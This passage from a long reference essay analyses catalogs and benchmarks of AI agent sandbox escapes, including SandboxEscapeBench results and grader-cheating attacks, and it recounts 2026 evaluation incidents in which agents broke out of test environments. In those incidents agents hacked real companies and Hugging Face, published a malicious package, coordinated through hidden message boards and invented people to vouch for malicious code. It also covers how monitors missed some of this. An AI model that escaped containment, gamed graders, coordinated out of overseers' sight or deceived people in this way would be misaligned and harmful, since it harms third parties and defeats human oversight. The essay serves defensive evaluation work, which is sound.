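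The rule is less helpful when permissions are too broad. In the Cowork case, a maintainer could reasonably argue either that the connection was not a zero-day or that publication should wait until Anthropic had narrowed the permission.

LOLAI follows LOLBAS in giving each product one entry. This helps a company decide whether its staff may use Cursor and what to log if they do. But several agents may share a weakness, and the maintainers would then have to describe it in each agent's entry. Agents also change faster than old Windows tools like Certutil, and a new version of a code editor can block a misuse that its entry describes. An entry for each method, listing the affected products and versions, would be easier to keep current.

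The larger difference is that LOLAI documents agents that somebody can turn against their users or employers, which an attacker can do entirely within the agent's normal permissions, without any escape. Conversely, LOLAI might list the product that the town library uses and explain that it can read files, but the entry would not cover the technician's mistake with the shared folder, because that mistake is not a property of the product.

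### Scoring the sandbox

The *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)* approaches the problem from the defender's side. It is a method for scoring sandboxes, written as instructions that a language model can follow. It divides a sandbox into seven layers:

1. isolation of the agent from the host;
2. limits on memory, processor time and other resources;
3. limits on files;
4. limits on network connections;
5. protection of passwords and other credentials;
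6. rules about individual actions, such as a ban on deleting a customer database;
7. logging.

Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4. A 1 means the agent can get around the restriction, for instance by ignoring a setting meant to route its traffic through a monitored connection. A 2 means separate software enforces the restriction, and a 3 means the operating system's kernel does. A 4 means the protection is structural, such as a sandbox with no network connection. The scores together form a short code. A product with the code 4/4/4/0/2/-/2 has very strong isolation but no network limits, so its agent could send out any secret it could read. The dash means the product does not address the sixth layer.

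The scores can depend on one another. An ordinary container, like the one in the library, scores 2 for isolation. An agent that escapes the container also escapes the file limits inside it, so those limits can't score more than 2 either. External logging can score higher because it keeps working after an escape.

The technician's mistake would not change the library's score if the reviewer worked only from the product's documentation. Similarly, a design without internet access would deserve the top score for its network layer even if somebody had accidentally connected one copy to the internet. The *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* warns that scores based only on documentation are preliminary and that high ones ideally require hands-on tests. Testing the container in use could reveal the shared folder.

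The taxonomy deliberately omits the agent's reasons for acting. It treats hidden instructions, model mistakes and misalignment (goals that differ from what people intended) as causes that a sandbox should withstand equally well. A reviewer can therefore describe a failed boundary without naming an adversary, which avoids the difficulty with ATLAS. The drawback is that the score doesn't measure how likely an agent is to test the boundary.

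An escape catalog could record both by using separate fields for the layer that failed and for whatever prompted the agent. Applied to four cases from this reference, the two fields might look like this:

| Case | Layer that failed | What prompted the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The invented library | Files | A routine task |
| Anthropic's evaluations | Network | A cybersecurity test |
| Claude Cowork | Network | Instructions that an outsider hid in a file |
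| Claude Code on GitHub | Credentials | Instructions that researchers hid in project content |

Some of these choices are debatable. In the Cowork case, for example, the network limits worked as configured, so a reviewer might instead blame the missing rules about individual actions.

Such fields might not require a new catalog. Cunningham and Dotter report that ATLAS has simplified how outsiders propose techniques, case studies and other changes. Someone could propose a small change, such as an optional field for cases without an adversary, and MITRE's response would show whether ATLAS can accommodate escapes or whether they need their own catalog.

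## SandboxEscapeBench, a set of known escapes used as a test

SandboxEscapeBench gives evaluators 18 escapes that an agent can attempt, while the "Escape to Host" entry in ATLAS gives them little to test. Researchers from the University of Oxford and AISI built the tasks from weaknesses that were already public, and AISI announced the benchmark on March 23, 2026. It is meant to measure models, but it is also the nearest thing so far to a catalog of escapes written as working tests. One of its experiments gives a rough idea of how much an agent might gain from reading such a catalog.

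### Eighteen weakened containers

In each task, an agent starts in a container with a deliberate weakness and has to read a file on the host, called the "flag." The agent can run commands, usually with administrator rights inside the container, and has a network connection. Marchand and colleagues did not tell it what the weakness was. Nobody monitored the container for intruders, so the agent had no need to hide what it was doing.

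The host in these tasks is a virtual machine with no known vulnerabilities. An agent that escapes the container is still inside the virtual machine, separated from the computer that runs the test.

Four tasks concern orchestration software, which manages containers across several machines. Eight concern the runtime (the software that starts and runs each container) or its settings. The remaining six concern the host's kernel. The researchers chose weaknesses that occur in real systems and that somebody had already demonstrated publicly. They also wrote a solution for every task to confirm that it was possible.

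Ten of the weaknesses have CVE numbers, the newest from 2024. The other eight are wrong settings or excessive rights. They include all six of the easiest tasks:

| Difficulty level | Tasks | Wrong settings or excessive rights | Flaws with a CVE number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| 4–5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The levels reflect how long a task would take a security professional who knows about container escapes, from under ten minutes at level 1 to an hour or two at level 5. One expert set the official ratings, and two others later rated the tasks independently. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. No two experts were ever more than two levels apart, but each pair chose the same level for only 9 to 11 of the 18 tasks. The ratings therefore separate easy tasks from hard ones fairly reliably,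 but the choice between neighboring levels, such as 3 and 4, is partly a matter of opinion.

### The first results

Marchand and colleagues first tested nine models, with five attempts planned per model on each task. Each attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Many attempts cost about a dollar.

OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of its attempts, with a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 60%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a similar success rate of 49% (39% to 59%). GPT-5.2 reached 27% (19% to 37%), and Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, reached 18% (11% to 27%). The researchers reported no successes at levels 4 and 5.

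GPT-5.2 scored lower than GPT-5, which is surprising because it is the newer model. The researchers suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. In about 92% of the failed runs they examined, GPT-5.2 stopped before using its budget, often after declaring the task impossible. The Claude models never stopped early. Many of the GPT models' failed runs also contain refusals, such as a demand for proof of authorization.

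The score therefore combines a model's ability to escape with its willingness to try. An operator shouldn't treat a refusal in a test as part of the containment, because the same model might be more willing if the request is worded differently or comes from hidden instructions.

### Attempts and tasks

An updated version of the paper includes later models, which could use 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times as many as before. The best of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, solved every task at least once and succeeded in 84% of its attempts (76% to 91%).

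| Model | Tokens allowed per attempt | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 18% | 4 of 18 (22%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 27% | 6 of 18 (33%) |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 49% | 9 of 18 (50%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 52% | 10 of 18 (56%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 64% | 15 of 18 (83%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 66% | 14 of 18 (78%) |
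| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 68% | 14 of 18 (78%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 84% | 18 of 18 (100%) |

The last two columns can rank models differently. GPT-5.5 had fewer successful attempts than Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 Pro but solved more of the tasks. The updated paper also reports that Opus 4.5 solved 56% of tasks at least once. Comparing that figure with Mythos Preview's 84%, which is the share of attempts that succeeded, would make the improvement look smaller than it was.

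The success rate per attempt is the better guide to a single run. An operator who runs an agent many times should care more about whether it ever gets out. If an agent has the same chance *p* of escaping in each of *n* independent runs, then

chance of at least one escape = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An agent with a 20% chance of solving a task in each run has a 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67% chance of solving it at least once in five runs. Even a 1% chance per run becomes about 63% over 100 runs. The share of tasks solved at least once can only rise with more attempts, so it means little without the number of attempts.

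The formula applies to one task at a time. Opus 4.5's 52% combines eight tasks it solved in every completed attempt, eight it never solved, and only two with mixed results. An operator whose sandbox had one of the first eight weaknesses could expect Opus 4.5 to escape on its first attempt if it tried. The eight tasks it never solved are harder to interpret, because after five failures in five attempts, the 95% interval for the true success rate still extends up to 43%.

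The eight tasks that Opus 4.5 always solved are the eight without CVE numbers, and it solved only two of the other ten. An operator could have checked every component against a vulnerability list and still had a sandbox that Opus 4.5 escaped every time. This suggests that evaluators should make wrong settings a high priority. It doesn't mean that models are especially good at exploiting them, because these were mostly the easier tasks.

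The updated figures also include two successes by Opus 4.5 on a level 5 task, although the text still reports none at that level. Opus 4.5 found one of the unintended solutions on the same task during development, so the first count may have excluded those runs.

It is hard to tell how much of the later improvement came from better models and how much from the larger token budget. In the first round, multiplying the budget by a given factor raised the success rate by roughly the same amount each time. A fair comparison would give old and new models the same number of tokens.

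The 84% figure may understate what Mythos Preview can do, because in all 14 of its failures it had made its own test environment unusable and could not continue. The other three later models did the same in 47% to 65% of their failures. An agent can therefore cause an outage even when it fails to escape. A catalog entry could list unexplained crashes as a possible sign of an attempted escape, though most crashes have other causes.

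### What a hint is worth

Marchand and colleagues repeated the tasks with a hint that identified the weakness by its class or CVE number, so the models only had to exploit it. Opus 4.5 succeeded twice as often on the hard tasks and used far fewer tokens. GPT-5's overall results hardly changed.

Hints helped both models considerably at budgets below about 100,000 tokens, so much of the early work must have been finding the weakness. With larger budgets, GPT-5 did about as well without the hint. The researchers suspect that it learned useful things about the container while searching, and that the hint made it narrow its search too soon. A simpler explanation is that, given enough time, GPT-5 usually found the weakness without the hint but failed to exploit it. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, and two models are too few to show which pattern is more common.

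This is some of the most direct evidence on whether a public catalog of escapes would help agents escape. It probably overstates the danger, because the hint told the model which weakness its container had, whereas an agent using a catalog would have to find out which of the listed weaknesses applied. An experiment closer to a real catalog would give the model descriptions of all 18 weaknesses at once. The models have also learned from public text that already describes many of these weaknesses, so a catalog entry might add little to what they know.

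The sandbox's operator can get more out of the same information than an agent can, because the operator can inspect the settings from outside and check for every weakness on the list without exploiting any of them. Knowing the class of weakness is often enough for the operator to find and repair the fault, while an agent also needs a working method of exploiting it. This favors publishing a short description of the class without the method, at least for the eight wrong settings.

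### What the tasks leave out

SandboxEscapeBench organizes its tasks around a survey of more than 200 weaknesses. The survey divides containers and what surrounds them into five layers, and the tasks cover three. The benchmark omits the application layer because flaws there depend on the particular program in the container, and the hardware layer because attacks there need special equipment and precise timing. As with ATT&CK, the coverage percentage depends on what is counted. The benchmark covers 60% of the layers, but its 18 tasks amount to less than a tenth of the weaknesses in the survey.

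Both figures apply only to known weaknesses, since no task required a model to discover a new flaw and no model did. Marchand and colleagues concluded in March that correctly configured and updated containers were still suitable for isolating the models of the time. But they advised developers to treat Docker containers, the most widely used kind, as insufficient by default, because many real setups are neither well configured nor up to date. OpenAI's models have since escaped a test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability, so a sandbox that passes all 18 tasks may still fail to contain a capable agent.

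Some familiar failures would not affect an agent's score. Every agent in the benchmark has internet access from the start, so an accidental connection like the one in Anthropic's evaluations would not count as an escape. An agent that misused an approved connection to send out a user's files, as Claude Cowork did, would also score zero because it never touched the flag.

The scores also don't measure whether a defender would have noticed anything, since nobody was monitoring the runs. A security team could test this by running the tasks with its normal logging turned on, writing detection rules from the logs, and repeating the runs to see whether the rules work, much as teams already do with Atomic Red Team's simulated attacks.

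The tasks can also test products that isolate agents. Edera's marketing page *Container Escape Benchmark* reports that the company ran every task against its own product and saw no escapes. The result is evidence about the listed weaknesses, and Edera has an interest in the outcome.

### When the best model solves everything

SandboxEscapeBench is already close to saturation, where the best models score so near perfect that a test becomes less useful for comparing them. Mythos Preview still failed 70% of its attempts at level 4, so scores can rise somewhat, but only two tasks are at that level. The published results do not include newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

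Public tests also become outdated. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* that vendors patch the flaws in a fixed test while solutions accumulate online, where later models can learn them. A higher score may then reflect memorized solutions. They cite intrusion-detection datasets that stayed in use for more than a decade despite being out of date within two years.

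Abdelnabi and colleagues propose treating a security benchmark like a consumer price index, which tracks a basket of goods that changes with what people buy. Some tasks would stay the same so that researchers could compare results over the years, and others would come from recent disclosures. A catalog of escapes could supply the new tasks if somebody kept it current.

AISI deals with the problem partly by using a private test set in its own evaluations. It limited the public release to known classes of weakness, "for security and evaluation integrity reasons." A model is much less likely to have seen the private tasks in training, but outsiders cannot check what those tasks cover or repeat the results.

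Marchand and colleagues defend the public release on two grounds. The tasks use well-known mistakes or weaknesses that the researchers introduced themselves, so they give attackers no new abilities. The benchmark also offers a safer way to measure a skill that anyone could measure unsafely by telling a model to break out onto a real computer. Both points are reasonable. Someone who wanted to exploit one of these weaknesses could already find a public demonstration.

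However, a developer could also use a benchmark's tasks and automatic success signal to train a model to escape better. A written catalog entry is harder to use this way. The private tasks reduce the risk only as long as they stay private.

Saturation is much less of a problem for testing sandboxes. If a weak model fails to escape, the sandbox may be sound or the model may lack the skill. Once a model can reliably exploit all the listed weaknesses, its failure to escape is better evidence that the sandbox does not have them. An operator could run the same tasks after every change to the setup, even when the scores no longer separate the leading models.

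### The unintended solutions

While Marchand and colleagues were developing the benchmark, models reached the flag in four ways the researchers had not planned. Two depended on how the researchers had set up the outer virtual machine. In the other two, the model used a different known flaw from the one the task was meant to test.

A benchmark needs what the researchers call task validity, meaning that an agent should be able to solve a task only if it has the skill being tested. An agent that takes an easier route may get credit for a level 5 escape without being able to carry one out. The researchers closed the four routes and read the records of successful runs to look for others.

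For an operator, all four were real findings, because the agent read a file it should not have been able to reach. AISI commented that gaps like these appear easily even when security-conscious teams design the containers. The researchers had planned 18 escapes and unknowingly built several more. If specialists overlook such gaps in a sandbox made for studying escapes, an ordinary operator probably will too. A catalog entry for each gap could help other teams check their own setups.

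Abdelnabi and colleagues derive a general rule from cases like these: "the evaluation environment must be more secure than the target being tested." In their example, an agent that has to find a flaw in a carefully reviewed cryptography library on an ordinary Linux system may find it easier to break out of its container and read the answer. They also cite an audit in which agents could exploit every task in some popular tests of programming agents.

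SandboxEscapeBench can satisfy this rule fairly easily because its targets are deliberately weakened containers. A benchmark in which agents must find new flaws in strong software needs a much stronger sandbox, because it gives the agent both a reason to look for weaknesses and the tools to exploit them.

Abdelnabi and colleagues distinguish between inner protections, which come from the model's training, and outer protections, which the environment enforces. They argue that current security benchmarks rely almost entirely on the inner kind. An operator could also use two of their remedies outside a benchmark.

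One option is to place canaries, which are hidden random values that an honest agent has no reason to read. If a canary appears in the agent's output, the agent has reached something it should not have, and the evaluator should discard the agent's score. The town library's technician could have put one in the staff folder. Unlike the flag in SandboxEscapeBench, a canary is something nobody tells the agent to look for, so it can also reveal an agent that leaves its container during routine work. It won't reveal an agent that copies a file without repeating its contents, unless someone also logs access to the file.

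The other remedy is to pay for an attack by instructing an agent to cheat and giving it a fixed budget, for example $10,000. If the agent hasn't broken the environment when the money runs out, the evaluator treats the environment as secure enough for tests that cost less than the budget to solve honestly. Abdelnabi and colleagues do not present this as a guarantee. In SandboxEscapeBench, success rose with larger budgets and with newer models, so an environment that survived a $10,000 attack this year would need another test with next year's models.

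### Research groups that don't cite each other

A second obstacle to better tests is that researchers working on related problems rarely use each other's work. Rashidi sorted the survey's 39 papers into 17 categories and found few citations between them. Five of the papers propose or evaluate ways of isolating agents, and six propose finer controls on what an agent may do, but none of the 11 compares an isolation method with an access-control method on a shared benchmark. Operators therefore can't tell from these papers which kind of protection would stop more attacks, or whether the two work better together.

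According to Rashidi, SandboxEscapeBench is one of the two closest things to a shared benchmark. The other is RedCode, which tests whether agents will run or write risky code. None of the surveyed papers used either one to compare containment setups. SandboxEscapeBench's 18 tasks would suit part of that comparison. Researchers could run the same agent in a plain container, a container with strict permission rules and a virtual machine, and see which weaknesses each left open.

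Researchers also describe the same kind of failure in different terms. Some study agents that check a file or web page and then act after it has changed. Others study agents that approve an outside tool once and keep trusting it after its behavior has changed. Rashidi argues that in both cases the agent relies on an old check, and that checking again right before acting might prevent either failure. The papers on one problem do not cite those on the other. A common catalog entry would give both groups one name for the failure and might help them find each other's defenses.

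Most of the surveyed defenses have also been tested only against attacks that their own designers wrote. Rashidi contrasts them with ShellSieve, a study that collected 1,709 real lists of commands that agents were forbidden to run. A language model suggested ways around the lists, and the researchers tried them in a sandbox. Between 69% and 98.6% of the lists failed, depending on the kind of workaround. Examples from real use seem to be a harsher test than invented ones, though this study measured only one rather crude kind of defense.

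Rashidi worked alone and assigned each paper to exactly one category, so a different classification might make the field look less divided. The classification is public as a data file, so others can dispute it. The comparison between isolation and access control would be missing however the categories were drawn.

### From loopholes to standard safeguards

In November 2026, *SINGULARITY-BENCH* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) went further and turned loopholes into safeguards that other evaluators could adopt. The benchmark asks agents to build parts of AI systems, such as software for training a language model. It is based on Harbor, a widely used framework for evaluating agents, which lets the agent work in a restricted container and then uses a more privileged program to grade the result.

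The researchers asked three language models to study the benchmark and suggest ways of cheating, and had a fourth carry out the suggestions. They list 22 attacks that succeeded against plain Harbor and six that also got past a language model assigned to review the agent's work. Some of the six are variants of the 22. At least one kind of loophole also appeared without any instruction to cheat. In an informal run of an earlier version, an agent used its connection to a model provider to test its work on models that the rules did not allow.

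Zhou and colleagues traced the attacks to a few general weaknesses and added five safeguards to Harbor. They call the result Breakwater.

| Weakness | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| The agent could replace standard software in its container | Fingerprint the software before and after the agent works, and reject the result if it has changed |
| An approved connection allowed more than its intended use | Route the agent's requests through a program that blocks unauthorized ones |
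| A hidden program could keep running during grading | Stop every program when the agent's time is up |
| The agent could rewrite the record of its actions | Keep a log outside the container that the agent can neither read nor change |
| The agent's code ran with the grader's rights | Run the code in a separate restricted container first |

Most of these attacks were attempts to get a higher grade, not to leave the sandbox. The table still resembles what a catalog of escapes could provide, because each row lists a general weakness and a countermeasure but no method of attack. The second row would also fit the Claude Cowork case. An evaluator can check for all five weaknesses without using Singularity-Bench.

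Breakwater caught all 28 listed attacks. That is encouraging but limited evidence, because the researchers designed the safeguards after seeing the loopholes those attacks revealed. They also published only a selection of the successful attacks. In a better test, a separate team with newer models and no list of the earlier attacks would try to find ways around Breakwater.

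## The evaluation incidents of 2026 and what they would add to a catalog

During 2026, AI agents being tested or trained at several organizations took unauthorized actions on real computer systems. Many were attempting capture-the-flag exercises, which are hacking tests with a hidden flag to find, as in SandboxEscapeBench. These incidents are the closest thing to field data for a catalog of escapes. They can also be used to check roughly whether a catalog entry would have reached anyone in time to help.

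### A flaw in a package server

The most serious known case involved Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet connection. Agents could install software only through an internal package server, which connected to the internet to fetch packages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another on this server in May, although OpenAI meant them to work separately. On May 26 an agent exploited a flaw in the server to send internet requests through it. Other agents learned of such methods from the notes.

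By July 4 the agents' traffic had disabled the server. Security staff rebuilt it, which erased the notes, and OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations. The agents soon found new flaws and set up another message board. Over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face's servers, using previously unknown flaws in the company's software and login credentials that people had left exposed online. They were looking for the answers to ExploitGym, the test they were taking. They obtained some private data and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

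ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Most of the agents already had the correct flag, which they could work out from the test's public code. But they had read that the grader also checked how an agent had found the flag, so they kept going. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, and the intrusion did not raise the agents' scores.

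Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI had a security alert on July 19. Its staff connected the alert with Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on July 21. One of OpenAI's teams had already seen both the notes and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled the server failure in July did not know what the notes meant. OpenAI also had automatic monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before acting, but did not run them on these evaluations.

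### Connections left open by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic began the search on July 23 and by the next day had found three incidents across six runs. In all of them, Claude had an internet connection that neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside company that built the tests, knew about.

In four of the runs, Claude attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It reached a database with several hundred rows of real data and, according to Anthropic's later assessment, deleted records. In another run, it published a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so before PyPI's security systems removed it. In the remaining run, Claude scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application,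 but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed, and revised its explanation of the attacks. In July it had blamed mainly operational mistakes, because Claude's reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. After further experiments it concluded that Claude had been too ready to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and too willing to risk harm to complete the task. Its account of the failed boundary, an open connection, did not change. A catalog's field for the failed boundary would therefore probably need fewer corrections than its field for what led the agent to act.

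Irregular tests models' hacking abilities for several developers and typically runs thousands of simulations in two or three days. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers usually check invented company names against real ones but missed a little-known website.

Other customers had similar cases. Willison (2026), a programmer who tracked the incidents on a blog, quotes OpenAI's report that one of its models had exploited a real website whose address matched a fictional target. Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark model had broken into another company after a misconfiguration by Irregular gave it internet access. Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May, once by guessing passwords and twice with credentials it found in a public repository. It stopped each time after determining that the company was real.

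Irregular attributes all the disclosures after Anthropic's to the same underlying issue, which it traces to a single test scenario. But Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents. All the cases involved an open connection, and the unlucky name explains only some of them.

On September 20, two months after the Hugging Face intrusion, a model in training gained limited internet access through a DNS resolver that OpenAI had misconfigured, according to a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026). A DNS resolver turns website names into network addresses. OpenAI's monitoring detected the access, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch failed during the incident.

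### Access that the operators had allowed

In one of its hacking evaluations, AISI deliberately gave agents internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs between July 25 and 28. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

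AISI stresses that no agent escaped its sandbox. It is less clear whether the agent reached something the operator meant to keep from it, which is the test proposed at the start of this reference. AISI had opened the connection so that agents could download tools, but it had not specifically told them to leave real people and organizations alone. A catalog that included only broken barriers would omit this case, although the attempt to deceive strangers makes it one of the more alarming incidents of the year.

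OpenAI's agents also misused web access during a research exercise unrelated to hacking. Willison says they exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks by editing public wikis. Four outside researchers discovered this, and three of them then reported that OpenAI agents had in May attacked RubyGems, a registry of Ruby software. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its own sites and found edits, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool and hundreds of thousands of data queries.

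On October 9 Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added four kinds of behavior that Anthropic considers much less severe than the earlier cases. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that a site had put behind a token or a fee, and worked around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. The New York Times, as quoted by Willison, reported that the agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. Only the workaround for the fetching tool clearly concerns containment, because the websites' owners, not the agent's operator, had set the other restrictions.

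### Discovery and delay

| Case | Boundary that failed | Who noticed | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Exploited flaw | Hugging Face, then an OpenAI alert | 54 days from first internet access to the alert; public 2 days later |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | Misconfiguration | Anthropic's review | Up to about 3 months undetected; public 6 days after discovery |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | Misconfiguration | Anthropic, while collecting records for outside reviewers | About 7 months undetected; public in September |
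| AISI | Permitted access misused | AISI's security monitoring | 3 days undetected; public a week later |
| OpenAI and Meta, at Irregular | Misconfiguration | Unclear | Public in early August |
| Google, three cases | Misconfiguration | Unclear | Happened in May; known to Google in July; public in September |
| OpenAI, public wikis | Permitted access misused | Outside researchers | About 4 months from the first edits to publication |
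| OpenAI, DNS resolver | Misconfiguration | OpenAI's monitoring | Apparently noticed the same day |
| Anthropic, October report | Mostly permitted access misused | Anthropic | Public on October 9 |

Organizations noticed incidents within days if some form of monitoring was running, even if they had not designed it for that purpose, but took months if nobody was watching. AISI's general security system raised an alert because data was leaving through an anonymity network, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

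The victims did not reliably detect the incidents either. Hugging Face detected its intruder, but neither of the two affected organizations that Anthropic first managed to reach had noticed anything. PyPI's systems removed the malicious package, possibly without anyone there knowing that an agent had written it.

Anthropic and AISI disclosed about a week after discovery, and OpenAI two days after its alert. Google, by contrast, told the public only after The Wall Street Journal asked. It said the intrusions had not warranted an announcement because its model did no harm and stopped.

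### Counts that are not rates

Anthropic's first report has 6 harmful runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. AISI's has 10 out of 122, or about 1 in 12. AISI's rate is almost 2,000 times higher, but this doesn't mean that its tests were that much more dangerous or that its agents behaved that much worse.

All of AISI's runs used two difficult hacking exercises with an open internet connection. Anthropic's runs covered many exercises and models, and in most of them the agent may have had no open connection to misuse. AISI also counts actions, whereas Anthropic counts incidents, and one agent produced most of AISI's 19 actions. AISI's runs were not independent of each other, because some agents found and reused accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left on the public internet.

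AISI's overall share of harmful runs also depends on how many times it ran each model. Mythos 5 had 9 harmful runs in 43 attempts (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol had 1 in 35 (3%).

The apparent rate of harmful runs depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic ran a second search of roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. It found no further cases as severe. Seven harmful runs in 481 million transcripts is about 1 in 69 million, so the apparent rate fell by a factor of nearly 3,000 even though the number of known harmful runs rose.

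Repeating a scenario under controlled conditions allows a more meaningful comparison between models. Anthropic gave several models a simulated exercise that it had deliberately misconfigured and that had no solution within the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 each did so about 30% of the time. Because the models faced the same situation, the difference probably reflects the models. The percentages still can't predict how often real escapes will happen, since a model may behave differently in a simulation and most real tasks are not broken in this way.

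### What the entries would contain

A technique catalog would not need to settle how many incidents there were. It would turn them into a short list of methods and conditions, which could look something like this:

| Possible entry | Where it occurred | A check or a trace |
|---|---|---|
| A test environment with an unintended internet connection | Irregular's tests for four developers | Try to reach the internet from inside before each run |
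| An invented target with a real organization's name | Irregular's tests | Search for the name again before each run |
| A helper service with more network access than the sandbox | OpenAI's package server | Log the service's own outgoing requests |
| Messages between separate runs through shared storage | OpenAI's package server, public wikis, AISI's tests | Look for text addressed to other agents |
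| A name-lookup service that gives a way out | OpenAI's DNS resolver | Include the service in tests of the boundary |
| Credentials that strangers have left exposed | OpenAI, Google | Flag logins with credentials the operator never issued |

Security teams already know most of these weaknesses. The messages between runs are the most distinctive addition and the strongest argument for giving agents their own entries. Ordinary intruders coordinate too, but operators of agent tests have tended to treat each run as a separate experiment. OpenAI found that agents passed on discoveries and even goals. One agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, but did so after another agent posted a message telling it to go.

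The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, sees the ingredients of a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine, because agents in separate sandboxes left instructions that changed what other agents did. Personal assistants could pass along hostile instructions in the same way, using email or shared documents instead of the package server.

The incidents also strengthen the case for recording details of the task, which ATLAS has no fields for. Reports from three organizations describe tasks that were impossible or broken. Many of OpenAI's agents were stuck on problems that no model had solved. Claude couldn't reach its intended target in several of the runs at Irregular, and in the January incident it broke into real systems after failing to abort its task. At AISI, faulty instructions in some runs led the agent to believe that the exercise had no solution within its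 scope. AISI cautions that this is only part of the explanation, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed.

### Whether an entry would have arrived in time

Irregular's cases appear to be a strong argument for sharing. Four developers ran into the same fault at the same contractor, and each learned of its own cases separately. The fault dates back to at least January. If someone had reported it then, the other developers could have checked their own tests months before the first headlines.

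But nobody had noticed it in January, so a catalog could have helped only if detection had been better. Irregular had also corrected the problem before Anthropic's disclosure on July 30, so a catalog entry published that day would have prevented none of Irregular's cases.

An entry could still have helped developers find past incidents. Once a competitor's blog post gave Anthropic a reason to look, it found its first three cases in only about a day. Its larger search checked all the transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, which any evaluator could also look for. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that matched, and the search re-identified all four incidents. The first step alone flagged nearly 2% of transcripts, almost all of them harmless, so the entry would have to include the review step too.

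The case for an early entry is stronger for OpenAI's message board. Staff saw the notes roughly six weeks before the intrusion into Hugging Face. If the people who rebuilt the package server had known that such notes could mean agents were coordinating, they might have kept the evaluations switched off. But an internal warning could have done the same, because the relevant knowledge was already inside the company.

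The main objection to a catalog is that most of the agents did nothing new. Anthropic describes weak passwords and services that required no login, and Gemini guessed passwords. A short checklist might have done more good. Anthropic gave one to its outside evaluators in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026):

- run hacking tests without internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation;
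- have the model try to escape first, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox;
- confirm that the exercise has a solution;
- tell the agent which systems it may touch, and write "you should not access the internet" instead of "you do not have internet access";
- monitor the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and end the run if it leaves its scope.

Checking the connection should have exposed the fault at Irregular. The wording of the instructions matters because Claude had been told in its prompts that there was no internet, so it had a reason to treat real websites as part of the simulation.

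Live monitoring also looks promising. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behavior in its incidents. Both companies ran these tests after they knew what to look for, so the monitors may do worse on an unfamiliar escape. One set of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, missed the PyPI case because Claude's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

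False alerts are a particular problem in hacking tests, where nearly everything an agent does looks hostile. Irregular says its incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run. At that rate, a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary runs would raise about a hundred false alerts for each real one.

Judging by these incidents, the checklist and live monitoring would probably have prevented more harm in 2026 than a catalog, but they would not have been enough on their own. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before the agents exploited unknown flaws in the package server, and the DNS mistake happened while the company was already rebuilding its defenses. Anthropic wrote most of its checklist after its own tests had gone wrong, and other evaluators could adopt it without having the same accident.

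### Informal lists

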